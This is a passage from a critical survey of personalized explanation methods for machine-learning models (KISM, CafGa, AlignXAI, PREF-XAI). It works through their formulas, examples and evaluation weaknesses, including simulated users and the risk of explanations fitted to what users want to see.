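The penalty reveals the substitution only if the program varies colour and provitamin A independently in the altered copies. Colour alone then predicts the output badly, so the error rises. If the copies preserve the correlation between the two features, the error stays low and the user has no warning.

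The thesis also acknowledges that an explanation built only from what users already believe can win their trust without representing the model. It recommends measuring separately how well an explanation fits the model and how well it fits the user. It also suggests checking beforehand whether the model and the user rely on similar features, for instance by comparing the user's list with the top features from LIME or SHAP. If the lists differ, the system could teach the user about the features missing from their list before explaining the prediction. Jeyasothy leaves this to future work, but it seems a better response than raising λ, because the disagreement may be what the user most needs to know.

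### Grouping words before scoring them

CafGa lets users choose which groups of words to score, without changing the scoring rule. Attribution methods for text usually score single words, which works better for short reviews than for long prompts to large language models. Meaning often depends on a phrase such as "made it worth it", and a hundred separate word scores are hard to read.

Users start by splitting the text into words, sentences or paragraphs, and can then make any phrase its own group. They also define a yes-or-no test of the model's answer, such as whether it contains the word "no". CafGa removes different combinations of groups, asks the model for ten answers to each altered prompt, and records how often the answers pass the test. KernelSHAP then estimates a Shapley value for each group.

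Grouping words leaves far fewer combinations to test. Ten groups have 1,024 possible combinations, while a hundred words have about 10³⁰, so a program can try only a tiny sample of them. CafGa also limits the number of altered prompts to keep waits short, which makes the scores rougher when there are many groups.

A group's score can also differ from the sum of its phrases' separate scores. Boyle and colleagues describe a prompt about a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare and a customer who loves beef but won't eat it raw. Suppose the model advises against the restaurant only if the prompt contains all three of the phrases "steak tartare", "only dish" and "don't want to eat raw meat", and otherwise recommends it. Scored separately, each phrase gets a third of the credit, so the two about the restaurant get two thirds together. If the user merges those two into one group, their share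 falls to a half, because the group and the remaining phrase have no effect without each other and so split the credit equally.

Both results are correct for the units they score. A group's score equals the sum of its words' scores when the model just adds up the words' effects, but language models rarely do. The user's choice of groups therefore affects what the scores measure, as the choice of baseline does, and a reader needs to see the groups to interpret the scores.

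### Deletion and insertion curves

CafGa checks each explanation with two curves. For the deletion curve, it removes groups from the prompt, from the highest score down, and plots how far the model's answer moves from the original. If the scores are right, the answer should change early. For the insertion curve, it starts with no groups and adds them in the same order, and the answer should quickly return to the original. The area under each curve gives a fidelity score. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of words removed or added, because counting groups would favour explanations with a few large groups.

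In the restaurant example, the user, a developer, wanted to know whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, advised against the restaurant for the right reason. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show which facts in them mattered. The developer then separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". These phrases got high scores, and fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

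The finer groups could have raised the fidelity score even if the sentence scores were correct, because removing a short decisive phrase changes the answer while removing fewer words than deleting the whole sentence. The developer also knew which phrases ought to matter before isolating them, which creates a risk of confirmation bias. The curves partly guard against this, because removing a phrase that the model didn't use would not have changed its answer.

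Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the check is partly circular, since CafGa computes the scores by removing words and then tests them by removing words. If missing words make the model behave strangely, that will affect both the scores and the curves. They also question whether the measure suits word groups at all, and call for more reliable measures.

### Building and comparing explanations

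The user study had two stages. In the first, ten people used CafGa. Six had experience with machine learning, but none had worked with attributions before. After watching an instructional video, each person built five explanations, one for each type of task, from judging the sentiment of a Yelp review to answering questions about a long article.

Participants then rated the tool from 1 to 7. The experienced group gave it 5.0 for ease of use, and the novices gave it 3.0. Yet the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the language model, slightly more than the experienced group's 5.8. These ratings are impressions, since nobody tested what the participants had understood.

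In the second stage, four people who had studied machine learning and worked with AI each compared ten sets of three explanations. From each set, they chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning and whether it was correct. One explanation in each set came from the first stage, and the other two came from the automatic methods MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, scores large units such as sentences first and then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library, groups neighbouring word fragments and gives everything in a group the same score.

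| Task | Built with CafGa | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in a prompt | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Questions about a long article | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All choices | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Random choices would have given each method about 33%, so the judges in this sample clearly preferred human groups. But the sample has only about 40 choices by four people, and some rows must be based on fewer than ten. The result suggests that people divide text more sensibly than these two programs do. However, the judges saw groups that someone else had made, so the result does not show that readers benefit from making their own, which is the argument for personalization.

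The comparison also did not test faithfulness. The judges chose by helpfulness, and Boyle and colleagues do not report fidelity scores for the three kinds of explanation. A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners by Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggests that human judgments should not replace such scores. Significantly more respondents thought that one way of measuring changes in the model's output gave more faithful explanations than another, but automatic tests had not shown this difference. The survey also found no significant preference between sentence scores and a mixture of sentences and smaller units. The size of the units may matter little, or people may want different sizes and their preferences may cancel out, but only the second explanation would be a reason to let each user choose.

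### Familiar features compared with familiar units

KISM and CafGa both let users shape an attribution, but they can make it less faithful in different ways. KISM keeps the features and shifts the scores towards the ones the user knows, so choosing a larger λ means accepting a less accurate description of the model. CafGa recomputes the scores for whatever groups the user chooses, and the user's expectations don't directly influence the result. Its main risk is that a group's score can hide the effects of the individual words in it.

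Suppose again that, in the film review "A dull horror film", the classifier gives "horror" a score of −0.5 and "dull" −0.1, and that the reader considers the genre irrelevant. If the reader tells KISM that "dull" is a familiar feature and leaves out "horror", the weight of "horror" shrinks. If the two words tend to occur together in the altered copies, some of the weight of "horror" moves to "dull", and the classifier seems to the reader to rely on the right word.

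If a CafGa user makes the phrase "dull horror film" one group, the group gets a single score of about −0.6. This would hide the classifier's reliance on genre, but the deletion curve would still look excellent because removing those three words changes the prediction. The user can split the group to see the −0.5 on "horror". A KISM user would have to set λ back to zero to see it, and the personalized scores don't show that this is needed.

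## Learning to rank LIME and SHAP outputs from pairwise choices

AlignXAI users only have to choose between finished explanations, whereas KISM users have to list the features they know and CafGa users have to divide up the text. AlignXAI produces many attributions of the same output, shows them to the user in pairs, and learns from the user's choices how to rank attributions of later outputs.

Amare presented the system in a project poster, *AlignXAI*, and submitted the work to CIKM 2026, a conference on information and knowledge management. Radwa El Shawi supervised the project, which the University of Tartu's *Student Project Results* (2026) lists among its master's projects. The figures come from the poster, not a full paper, and the poster omits some details needed to interpret them.

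### Stating weights in AutoXAI

Amare compares AlignXAI with an earlier system, AutoXAI, whose users state their preferences as numbers. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, designed it to choose an explanation method and its settings. The user gives each quality of an explanation a weight, where 1 is the default and 0 means that the quality doesn't matter. AutoXAI then looks for the settings with the highest

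score = (1/n) Σ w_q · s_q

where n is the number of qualities, w_q is the user's weight for quality q, and s_q is the explanation's result on a test of that quality, rescaled so that the tests are comparable.

In the team's main example, a data scientist needs explanations for a physician who uses a neural network to predict how patients' diabetes will progress. They give fidelity a weight of 2, robustness to small changes in the input a weight of 1, and compactness (using few features) a weight of 0.5. The table shows the results for three LIME explanations and one SHAP explanation. The last column shows the score recalculated with half the weight on compactness.

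| Explanation | Robustness | Fidelity | Compactness | Score | Score with compactness at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1 feature | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 0.910 |
| LIME, 3 features | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 0.957 |
| LIME, 5 features | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| SHAP, 1 feature | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 | −0.400 |

Fidelity had four times the weight of compactness, but the LIME explanation with the lowest fidelity ranked first. Halving the weight on compactness would have put the three-feature explanation first. A physician could hardly know in advance which of the two weights to ask for. Cugny and colleagues therefore want users to see explanations of different sizes before choosing one, and they warn that an explanation with few features can hide a bias in the model. The physician and the data scientist are fictional, and Cugny and colleagues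 left testing with real users to later work.

SHAP's low fidelity may be partly due to how fidelity was tested. The program changes the input slightly, multiplies each change by the feature's score, and checks whether the total matches the change in the output. For f = 2a + 3b at (4, 2), raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. The slopes (2, 3) predict this rise, but the contributions (8, 6) predict a rise of 0.8. Both attributions are correct, but this "correctness" score favours slopes because it measures how the output responds to small changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods had similar fidelity on a second diabetes data set.

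### Eighteen candidates for one prediction

AlignXAI begins by running four attribution methods with different settings, which gives 18 candidate explanations of one prediction.

| Method | Settings | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 50, 100 or 200 altered copies, with a neighbourhood width of 1.5, 2 or 3 | 9 |
| SHAP | 50, 100 or 150 background examples | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20, 40 or 60 steps | 3 |
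| Causal SHAP | 20, 30 or 40 coalitions | 3 |

SHAP's background examples supply values for the features it treats as unknown. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up the model's slopes along the way. Causal SHAP is a variant of SHAP that accounts for cause and effect among the features. A coalition is a set of features that Causal SHAP treats as known.

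Most of these settings control only how much computation goes into an estimate, but LIME's neighbourhood width changes what is being estimated. The 18 candidates therefore estimate about six different quantities, each at three levels of precision. If a user prefers LIME with 50 altered copies to LIME with 200 at the same width, they are probably responding to random variation in the estimates.

Integrated Gradients also needs a model with useful gradients, which a decision tree lacks because its output changes in jumps. AlignXAI records whether each method is applicable, which presumably deals with such cases, though Amare reports 18 candidates for every prediction.

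### Quality scores and the Pareto filter

The program next scores each candidate on several qualities. They come from a list of twelve that Nauta and colleagues compiled in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). Amare's diagram names five of them:

- Correctness is faithfulness to the model.
- Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
- Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations.
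- Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Compactness means that the explanation is short.

Amare's text adds confidence but gives no formulas for any of the scores. Nauta and colleagues also list coherence, their term for plausibility, and keep it separate from correctness. Amare does not mention coherence.

A Pareto filter then removes every dominated candidate, meaning one for which another candidate is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the same idea to find explanations that cannot be made more accurate without becoming harder to understand, or easier to understand without becoming less accurate. The table applies the filter to four invented candidates with two scores each.

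| Candidate | Correctness | Compactness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Kept |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | Kept |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | Removed, because B is better on both |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | Kept |

The filter prevents pointless losses of correctness but sets no minimum for it. A candidate with a correctness of 0.05 would remain if it were the most compact. The filter also removes fewer candidates as the number of scores grows, because a single top score is enough to keep a candidate. If the scores were independent, an average of 3.5 out of 18 candidates would remain with two scores, 7 with three, and 13 with five.

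### Learning a user's weights

The user now chooses between pairs of the surviving candidates. In Amare's experiments the user was a program. Each simulated user had a hidden set of weights w, drawn at random around one of several typical profiles, and valued an explanation e at U(e) = w · m(e), where m(e) is the list of quality scores. It then chose according to the Bradley-Terry model with an added noise parameter τ:

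P(A over B) = σ((U(A) − U(B)) / τ)

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 0.2 and compactness a weight of 0.8. Candidate A is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and candidate B is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. With τ = 0.2, the user picks B with probability σ(0.40 / 0.2) = σ(2) ≈ 88%, although B is much less correct. With τ = 1, that probability would be only about 60%. The user would need to give correctness a weight above 0.6 to prefer A.

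AlignXAI learns from these choices with a ranking support vector machine, or ranking SVM. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used this kind of method to order search results according to what people had clicked on. The program describes each explanation by a list of numbers φ(e) and looks for weights θ that minimize

½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ, where θ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every choice

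The chosen explanation should score at least one point more than the rejected one. Each ξ is the shortfall for one choice, C sets how heavily shortfalls count, and the first term keeps the weights small. The method still works with noisy choices because it allows a shortfall on some of them.

The program can learn little about a user from one choice. If it knew only that the user had picked B over A, and considered only their correctness and compactness scores, the smallest weights giving B a one-point lead would be about −0.77 for correctness and 1.15 for compactness, and it would conclude that the user dislikes correctness. It needs other comparisons, such as pairs that are equally compact, to learn that the user's weight on correctness is small but positive.

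The list φ(e) contains the quality scores, the settings, the applicability of the method, and descriptions of the data set and the explained model. These descriptions are meant to supply context, but with a linear utility they can't affect the ranking. All the candidates for one prediction share the same data set and model, so the descriptions add the same amount to every candidate's score. Learning that a user wants shorter explanations for one model than for another would require utility terms that combine the model's description with compactness.

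For a new prediction, the program generates and scores candidates again, then recommends the k explanations with the highest learned utility, where k is 3, 5 or 8.

### Agreement with the simulated users

Amare tested AlignXAI on COMPAS and on two financial data sets, Bank Marketing and German Credit, with four kinds of model for each. He measured success by the Spearman correlation between the program's ranking and the simulated user's, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. One set of tests used all the quality scores, and another used only correctness, continuity and compactness. The table gives some of the results for k = 3.

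| Data set and model | All scores, AlignXAI | All scores, AutoXAI | Three scores, AlignXAI | Three scores, AutoXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, decision tree | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Bank Marketing, decision tree | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Bank Marketing, gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

With all the scores, AlignXAI did better than AutoXAI in all 36 combinations of data set, model and k. With three scores, it did better in 34, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. AlignXAI did worst on Bank Marketing, where its correlations with three scores and k = 3 ranged from 0.00 to 0.38, compared with 0.61 to 0.82 on the other two data sets. Amare does not discuss why.

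The correlation of 0.00 for gradient boosting may be well above chance. When Amare trained the program on random choices, its correlations at k = 3 were between −0.46 and −0.64, whereas random orders of the same items would average about zero. The measure may compare two top-three lists and place anything missing from a list at the bottom of it. That would explain the negative values, because two random lists of three drawn from 13 candidates would then have an average correlation of about −0.6. Even so, the program's three recommendations often differed from the user's favourites.

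The advantage over AutoXAI is also hard to interpret. Amare writes that AutoXAI used explicit priorities among the metrics, but doesn't specify whether these were the simulated user's own weights. If AutoXAI had applied the user's exact weights to the same scores, it would have reproduced the user's ranking, so the gap shows what is lost when the stated weights or the scaling are wrong. The experiment doesn't test how wrong real users' stated weights would be.

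Most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20 comparisons, and Amare concludes that a small amount of feedback is enough. However, the poster's graph counts comparisons for each prediction used in training. Amare does not give the number of training predictions, but 50 of them would mean 500 to 1,000 choices, far more than most people would make.

### Where real readers may differ

The simulated users' utility was a weighted sum of quality scores, and AlignXAI fits a weighted sum of a list that includes those same scores, so it only had to recover the weights. The simulation is a reasonable check that the software works, and the random-choice test confirms that the software learns from the feedback. But the simulation is very weak evidence that AlignXAI could learn what a person wants, because people may not choose by such a formula.

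Readers see an attribution but not its correctness score, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. A simulated user can give correctness a weight of 0.8 and choose accordingly, but a person with the same priorities would have to guess which explanation was more correct unless the system displayed the scores.

People also care about what an explanation contains. A loan officer may prefer attributions that give past defaults high scores, because that is what loan officers expect. φ(e) doesn't record which features got high scores, so AlignXAI cannot learn this preference. This gives some protection against favouring explanations because they name the officer's favourite feature. But AlignXAI would still learn from the officer's choices, and might infer a preference for compactness if the chosen explanations happened to be short.

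Even a reader who cared only about the measured qualities might not combine them as a weighted sum. For example, a reader might reject any explanation with a correctness below 0.6 and then choose the most compact one left, which is candidate D. No weighted sum with positive weights ranks D first, because A scores higher than D when correctness has more than half the weight, and B scores higher than D otherwise. Limits of this kind are a natural way to treat correctness, and Jeyasothy and colleagues included them in their rule for combining a penalty with incompatibility.

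Tests with people are feasible. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, which also learns from pairwise choices, tested its method with artificial users and then with real ones. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) reduces user effort by asking users to rank a few explanations, though these are rules rather than attributions.

A study with real readers would also need to report how correct the recommended explanations were. Amare reports only how well the rankings matched, so recommending B to the user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 counts as a success.

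## Learning to rank rules from a user's short ordering

AlignXAI can learn how short or how correct a user wants explanations to be, but not which features they want to read about. PREF-XAI, which Greco and colleagues published in April 2026, learns both kinds of preference. It explains a prediction with if-then rules instead of feature scores, and users rank a few of the rules by preference. Its scoring formula could also rank shortened LIME or SHAP explanations, since these also include only some features.

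### Building rules from the network's own answers

PREF-XAI explains a small neural network that sorts inputs into two classes. After training the network, PREF-XAI replaces each training example's label with the network's prediction, so rules learned from the relabelled data describe the network's predictions rather than the true classes.

The program then divides each numerical feature into a few intervals and runs Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations of values that often occur together. Each combination becomes the "if" part of a rule. For example, if a tumour has low grades for cell size, bare nuclei and nucleoli, the network predicts it is benign.

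A rule's confidence is the share of matching examples for which the network makes the rule's prediction. Greco and colleagues keep only rules with a confidence of 1.0, which have no exceptions in the data. To explain a new prediction, PREF-XAI collects the rules that match the input and give the same prediction as the network. Earlier methods such as Anchors return a single rule, but PREF-XAI may find dozens and has to choose among them.

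### Scoring the rules

The utility of a rule r is

U(r) = Σ wⱼ + w_s · support + w_c · confirmation − w_l · (conditions / features)

where the sum covers every feature j that appears in the rule. The other terms measure properties of the rule:

- Support is the share of all examples that match both the rule's conditions and its prediction.
- Confirmation is the share of examples in the predicted class that meet the conditions, minus the share in the other class that meet them.
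- The last term penalizes length. It divides the number of conditions in the rule by the number of features in the data.

The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so the formula can represent a user's indifference to a feature but not a wish to avoid it.

The program doesn't ask for these weights. It asks the user to rank some of the rules from r₁ (best) to r_h (worst), and then solves a linear program, which is an optimization problem with only linear formulas:

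maximize ε, where U(r_k) ≥ U(r_{k+1}) + ε for every neighbouring pair in the user's order

Maximizing ε makes the smallest gap between neighbouring rules as wide as possible. If the maximum ε is positive, the weights reproduce the user's order exactly.

### Fifteen rules for a benign tumour

Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with a tumour that the network classified as benign, taken from the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The paper mentions 16 matching rules but lists 15. A simulated user with hidden weights ranked ten of them in the order r3, r6, r9, r7, r12, r10, r8, r14, r0, r2.

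The order contains clues to the weights. For example, r9 and r12 both include clump thickness and adhesion, but r9 adds cell size and r12 adds cell shape. Their support is nearly equal, so ranking r9 higher implies that cell size has more weight than cell shape. The linear program combines all such clues and returns these weights:

| Term | Hidden weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cell size | 0.153 | 0.227 |
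| Nucleoli | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Cell shape | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Mitoses | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Adhesion | 0.096 | 0.124 |
| Clump thickness | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Epithelial cell size | 0.025 | 0 |
| Bare nuclei | 0.025 | 0 |
| Chromatin | 0.009 | 0 |
| Support | 0.114 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| Length penalty | 0.157 | 0 |

Rule r5 includes cell size, bare nuclei and nucleoli, and has a confirmation of 0.798. Its score is

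0.227 + 0 + 0.192 + 0.180 × 0.798 ≈ 0.563

This is the highest score of all, although the user never ranked r5. The next table shows the seven rules with the highest scores.

| Rule | Features | Score | Place by learned weights | Place by hidden weights | Place in user's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5 | Cell size, bare nuclei, nucleoli | 0.563 | 1 | 1 | Not ranked |
| r3 | Cell size, cell shape, bare nuclei | 0.524 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
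| r11 | Clump thickness, cell size, nucleoli | 0.512 | 3 | 2 | Not ranked |
| r6 | Cell shape, bare nuclei, nucleoli | 0.483 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| r9 | Clump thickness, cell size, adhesion | 0.442 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| r7 | Cell shape, bare nuclei, mitoses | 0.401 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| r12 | Clump thickness, cell shape, adhesion | 0.360 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Two unranked rules reach the top three because they combine cell size and nucleoli, the features with the highest learned weights. None of the ten ranked rules contains both features. Maximizing ε also spaces the scores of the user's first five rules evenly, 0.041 apart.

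### A nearly correct ranking from incorrect weights

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs, and the rankings by learned and hidden weights differ on only three: r3 and r11, r4 and r10, and r8 and r13. Tau is (102 − 3) / 105 ≈ 0.94.

The paper gives 0.4095, which is 43/105. Comparing the two printed lists position by position, as if each rule's number were its rank, gives exactly this value, so it probably comes from a programming error. If the same code produced the rank correlations in the main experiments, those are unreliable too. The error wouldn't affect the overlap between the two top fives, which is perfect in this example.

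The weights themselves agree much less, with a tau of 0.2961. Greco and colleagues call this "substantial alignment". However, the program gave no weight to support, which mattered to the user, and a weight of 0.180 to confirmation, which hardly mattered to the user. They consider this harmless because support and confirmation are often strongly correlated.

With a confidence threshold of 1.0, a rule's support and confirmation are exactly proportional. No tumour in the other class meets the rule's conditions, so the rule's confirmation is its support divided by the share of tumours predicted benign. In this example, confirmation is about 1.55 times support for every rule, so no ordering of these rules, however long, could show which measure a user cares about.

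The learned weight for the length penalty also became zero, although its hidden weight was the largest. Twelve of the 15 rules have three conditions and the other three have two, so the ordering contained little information about length. The learned weights could therefore fail on a prediction whose rules vary more in length. They would also give the user a misleading summary of their preferences.

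### Choosing among the weights that fit

Both the hidden and the learned weights reproduce the user's ten-rule ordering, but they rank r3 and r11 differently. In general, many sets of weights fit an ordering, and *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) calls choosing only one "unjustified or at least arbitrary". Robust ordinal regression, which Greco and two co-authors introduced in 2008, considers every set that fits.

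*Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines two preference relations. An option is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as high under every set of weights that fits the user's ordering, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. In the tumour example, r3 and r11 are each possibly preferred to the other, while r10 is necessarily preferred to r13. r10 and r13 differ only in whether they include cell size or cell shape, and the user had already shown which of these they prefer by ranking r9 above r12.

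PREF-XAI doesn't show users which preferences are necessary. It condenses the possible weights into a recommendation, and Greco and colleagues compare three ways of doing so:

- **Maximum ε** uses the weights from the linear program above.
- **The centroid** is the average of 10,000 sets of weights drawn at random from all those that fit.
- **First rules** takes the same 10,000 sets and recommends every rule that comes first under at least one of them.

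The random sets of weights come from hit-and-run sampling. The program starts from one set that fits, picks a random line through it, and moves to a random point on that line within the region of weights that fit. It then repeats this from the new point. After many steps, the samples cover the region evenly.

In the example, the maximum-ε weights lie on the edge of this region because five of the 12 are exactly zero, although Greco and colleagues describe them as lying deep inside it. The linear program keeps the rules' scores apart but does not keep the weights away from zero. The centroid avoids this problem because an average of many samples is rarely zero.

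All three methods require at least one set of weights that fits the user's ordering. Suppose a user ranks r9 above r12 because they like cell size alongside adhesion, but ranks r13 above r10 because they prefer cell shape alongside bare nuclei. No weights can reproduce both choices, since the formula gives a feature the same value in every rule. The ranking SVM in AlignXAI would accept some error and continue, but the linear program in PREF-XAI does not allow for inconsistent answers.

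### Results on customer and credit data

The main experiments used data on customers leaving a bank, customers leaving a telecoms firm, and homeowners' credit risk (the HELOC data set). Greco and colleagues used simulated users rather than people. They gave each user random weights, and the users ranked random samples of rules without error. These users followed the same formula that the program fits, so the objection to AlignXAI's simulated users applies here too.

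Maximum ε and the centroid both recovered most of the users' true top five and top ten rules in the median case, while first rules did notably worse. The centroid was usually slightly ahead of maximum ε, and some of the differences were statistically significant. The paper shows these results only as box plots. It does give exact figures for how many unranked rules the program placed above the user's first choice, on average:

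| Data set | Network's accuracy | Centroid | Maximum ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 86.4% | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| Telecoms customers | 95.8% | 4.60 | 5.37 |
| HELOC | 76.7% | 3.01 | 3.54 |

Greco and colleagues treat a higher number of discovered rules as a greater capacity for discovery, and suggest maximum ε for users who want to see as many new rules as possible. But a user who ranks k rules chosen at random from n will on average miss (n − k) / (k + 1) rules they would prefer to all the ones they ranked, or about 4.5 when ranking 10 rules out of 60. The number of discoveries therefore depends heavily on how many rules there are to discover. The paper also doesn't report how many of the promoted rules the user would have put first, so the extra discoveries from maximum ε could be mistakes.

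Longer orderings gave better results up to about 12 to 14 rules. Greco and colleagues recommend 7 to 12 as a compromise between accuracy and effort, though they didn't measure effort. Ranking ten rules is a lot of work to explain one prediction, and in the tumour example it only determines the order of five more. The method would be more practical if the weights carried over to later predictions, but the experiments tested them only on other rules for the same prediction.

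### What a confidence of 1.0 guarantees

Greco and colleagues' confidence threshold guarantees that the rules and the network give the same outputs on the data that produced the rules. This is narrower than their claim that the threshold "guarantees perfect fidelity" and makes the rules "an exact logical representation" of the network's predictions.

The guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study explanations that meet this same standard, and give an example with two yes-or-no features:

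| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The rule "if feature 2 is 0, the output is 0" has no exceptions in the data, but it fails on x₃, so adding x₃ to the data would eliminate the rule. Testing a rule against a sample is quick, but testing it against every possible input is generally intractable.

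Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, measured the difference on 30 data sets. They built rules from the predictions of three types of model and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. With their most precise method, kappa was 0.99 to 1.00 on the training data but only 0.82 to 0.83 on new data.

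Amgoud and colleagues also point out that rules without exceptions can contradict each other, because an input outside the data may satisfy two rules with opposite predictions. In the study by Kozielski and colleagues, a loan applicant met the conditions of two contradictory rules that both had perfect precision. Under one rule, the model rates applicants as good risks if their instalments are between 75.18 and 76.12. Under the other, it rates them as bad risks if they borrow between 1,804 and 1,843 and their instalments are at most 100.69.

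Kozielski and colleagues propose showing users such contradictory rules. PREF-XAI discards any rule that disagrees with the network's prediction, so its users would see only the rules for "good risk". This hides the contradiction, which is a sign that the rules may not generalize.

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, instead add conditions to rules that conflict with their neighbours. On six data sets, this reduced their measure of contradiction by about 11% with almost no change in how well the rules predicted the true classes. In a test on coal-mining machinery, they also corrected rules that conflicted with experts' rules, and contradiction fell by 69%. But a rule that predicts the true class better, or agrees more with experts, may describe the model less accurately, because the model can be wrong.

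### Many rules pass, and preference chooses

Even if an explanation matched the network's output on every input, that would not show which features the network used. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features that are always equal. If the network uses only one of them, an explanation that uses only the other will still match every output.

Medical features often vary together, though they are rarely identical. Rules r5 and r12 for the benign tumour share no features, and both have a confidence of 1.0. Each rule describes a pattern in the network's predictions but is not evidence that the network relied on the features in the rule. A reader who sees only r5 will probably assume that the network relied on r5's features.

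Some conditions may not contribute to the pattern. In r7, the condition on mitoses is a grade from 1 to 10, which appears to be the whole scale. If so, every tumour meets it, and low grades for cell shape and bare nuclei are enough for a rule without exceptions. The third condition is then also unnecessary in r3, r6, r8 and r13, which include the same two conditions. The formula still raises each rule's score for its extra feature. For example, cell size contributes 0.227 to r3's score of 0.524, although the rule would hold without it. The user's preferences in effect determine which unnecessary feature appears near the top of the list.

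Amgoud and colleagues call an explanation irreducible if it has no unnecessary conditions. A program could enforce this by deleting each condition in turn and checking for exceptions. They also prove that no method working from a sample can guarantee irreducible explanations for every input while ensuring that explanations of opposite predictions never fit the same input.

The rules that Kozielski and colleagues built also tended to contain the wrong features. For each rule, the team compared its features with an equal number of the model's most important ones, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The median overlap was 0 for two types of model and 0.11 for the third. Part of the mismatch may be legitimate, because the team ranked importance over the whole data set, and a feature that rarely matters can still decide one case. But rules from Anchors had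 an average overlap of only 0.34 to 0.42 with SHAP's ranking for the same prediction.

Their study also shows that agreement with a model's outputs is weak evidence of how the model works. They built a second set of rules from the original labels instead of the model's predictions. For two of the three model types, these rules agreed with the model on new data slightly better than the rules built from its predictions, with a kappa of 0.84 for both, compared with 0.83 and 0.82. Two reasonably accurate predictors of the same outcome will agree most of the time, even if they work very differently.

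Choosing among such rules by their features can mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. They then built a model that used race and gender, which the students had rejected, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had wanted. To explain this model, they searched for accurate sets of rules that left out the rejected features and included the wanted ones.

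The resulting explanation matched 98.2% of the model's predictions. Of the students who saw it, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model's actual rules. The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference is very large. Among students who saw an equally accurate explanation that included race and gender, 10% said they would trust the model.

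Unlike Greco and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive users, but both methods reward rules for containing features that users want to see. A confidence of 1.0 would not have exposed the deception. In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the bail model, and only one trusted the model. A version of PREF-XAI could similarly let users look up rules containing features they had ranked low.

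Another precaution is to build the rules from features that influence the model's predictions before applying any preferences. When Kozielski and colleagues made their program try the most important features first, the average overlap rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, though agreement with the model's predictions fell somewhat. The improvement is partly circular, since the study used the same importance rankings to guide the program and to measure its success. It also depends on methods such as SHAP ranking features correctly.

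An easier precaution is to describe the rules more modestly. Rudin suggests calling approximations of this kind "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. "The network called every tumour like this in our data benign" is true of both r5 and r12, so a user can choose either without being misled. PREF-XAI doesn't test the separate claim that the network called a tumour benign because of its cell size.

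## Choosing explanation formats by user approval or task performance

AlignXAI and PREF-XAI were tested with simulated users, so those tests can't show how often people prefer explanations that don't help them. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues studied this problem with real participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2024). Their program chose the format of each explanation based on the participant's approval of that format, how often the participant had made correct decisions with it, or both.

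### Directing a simulated car

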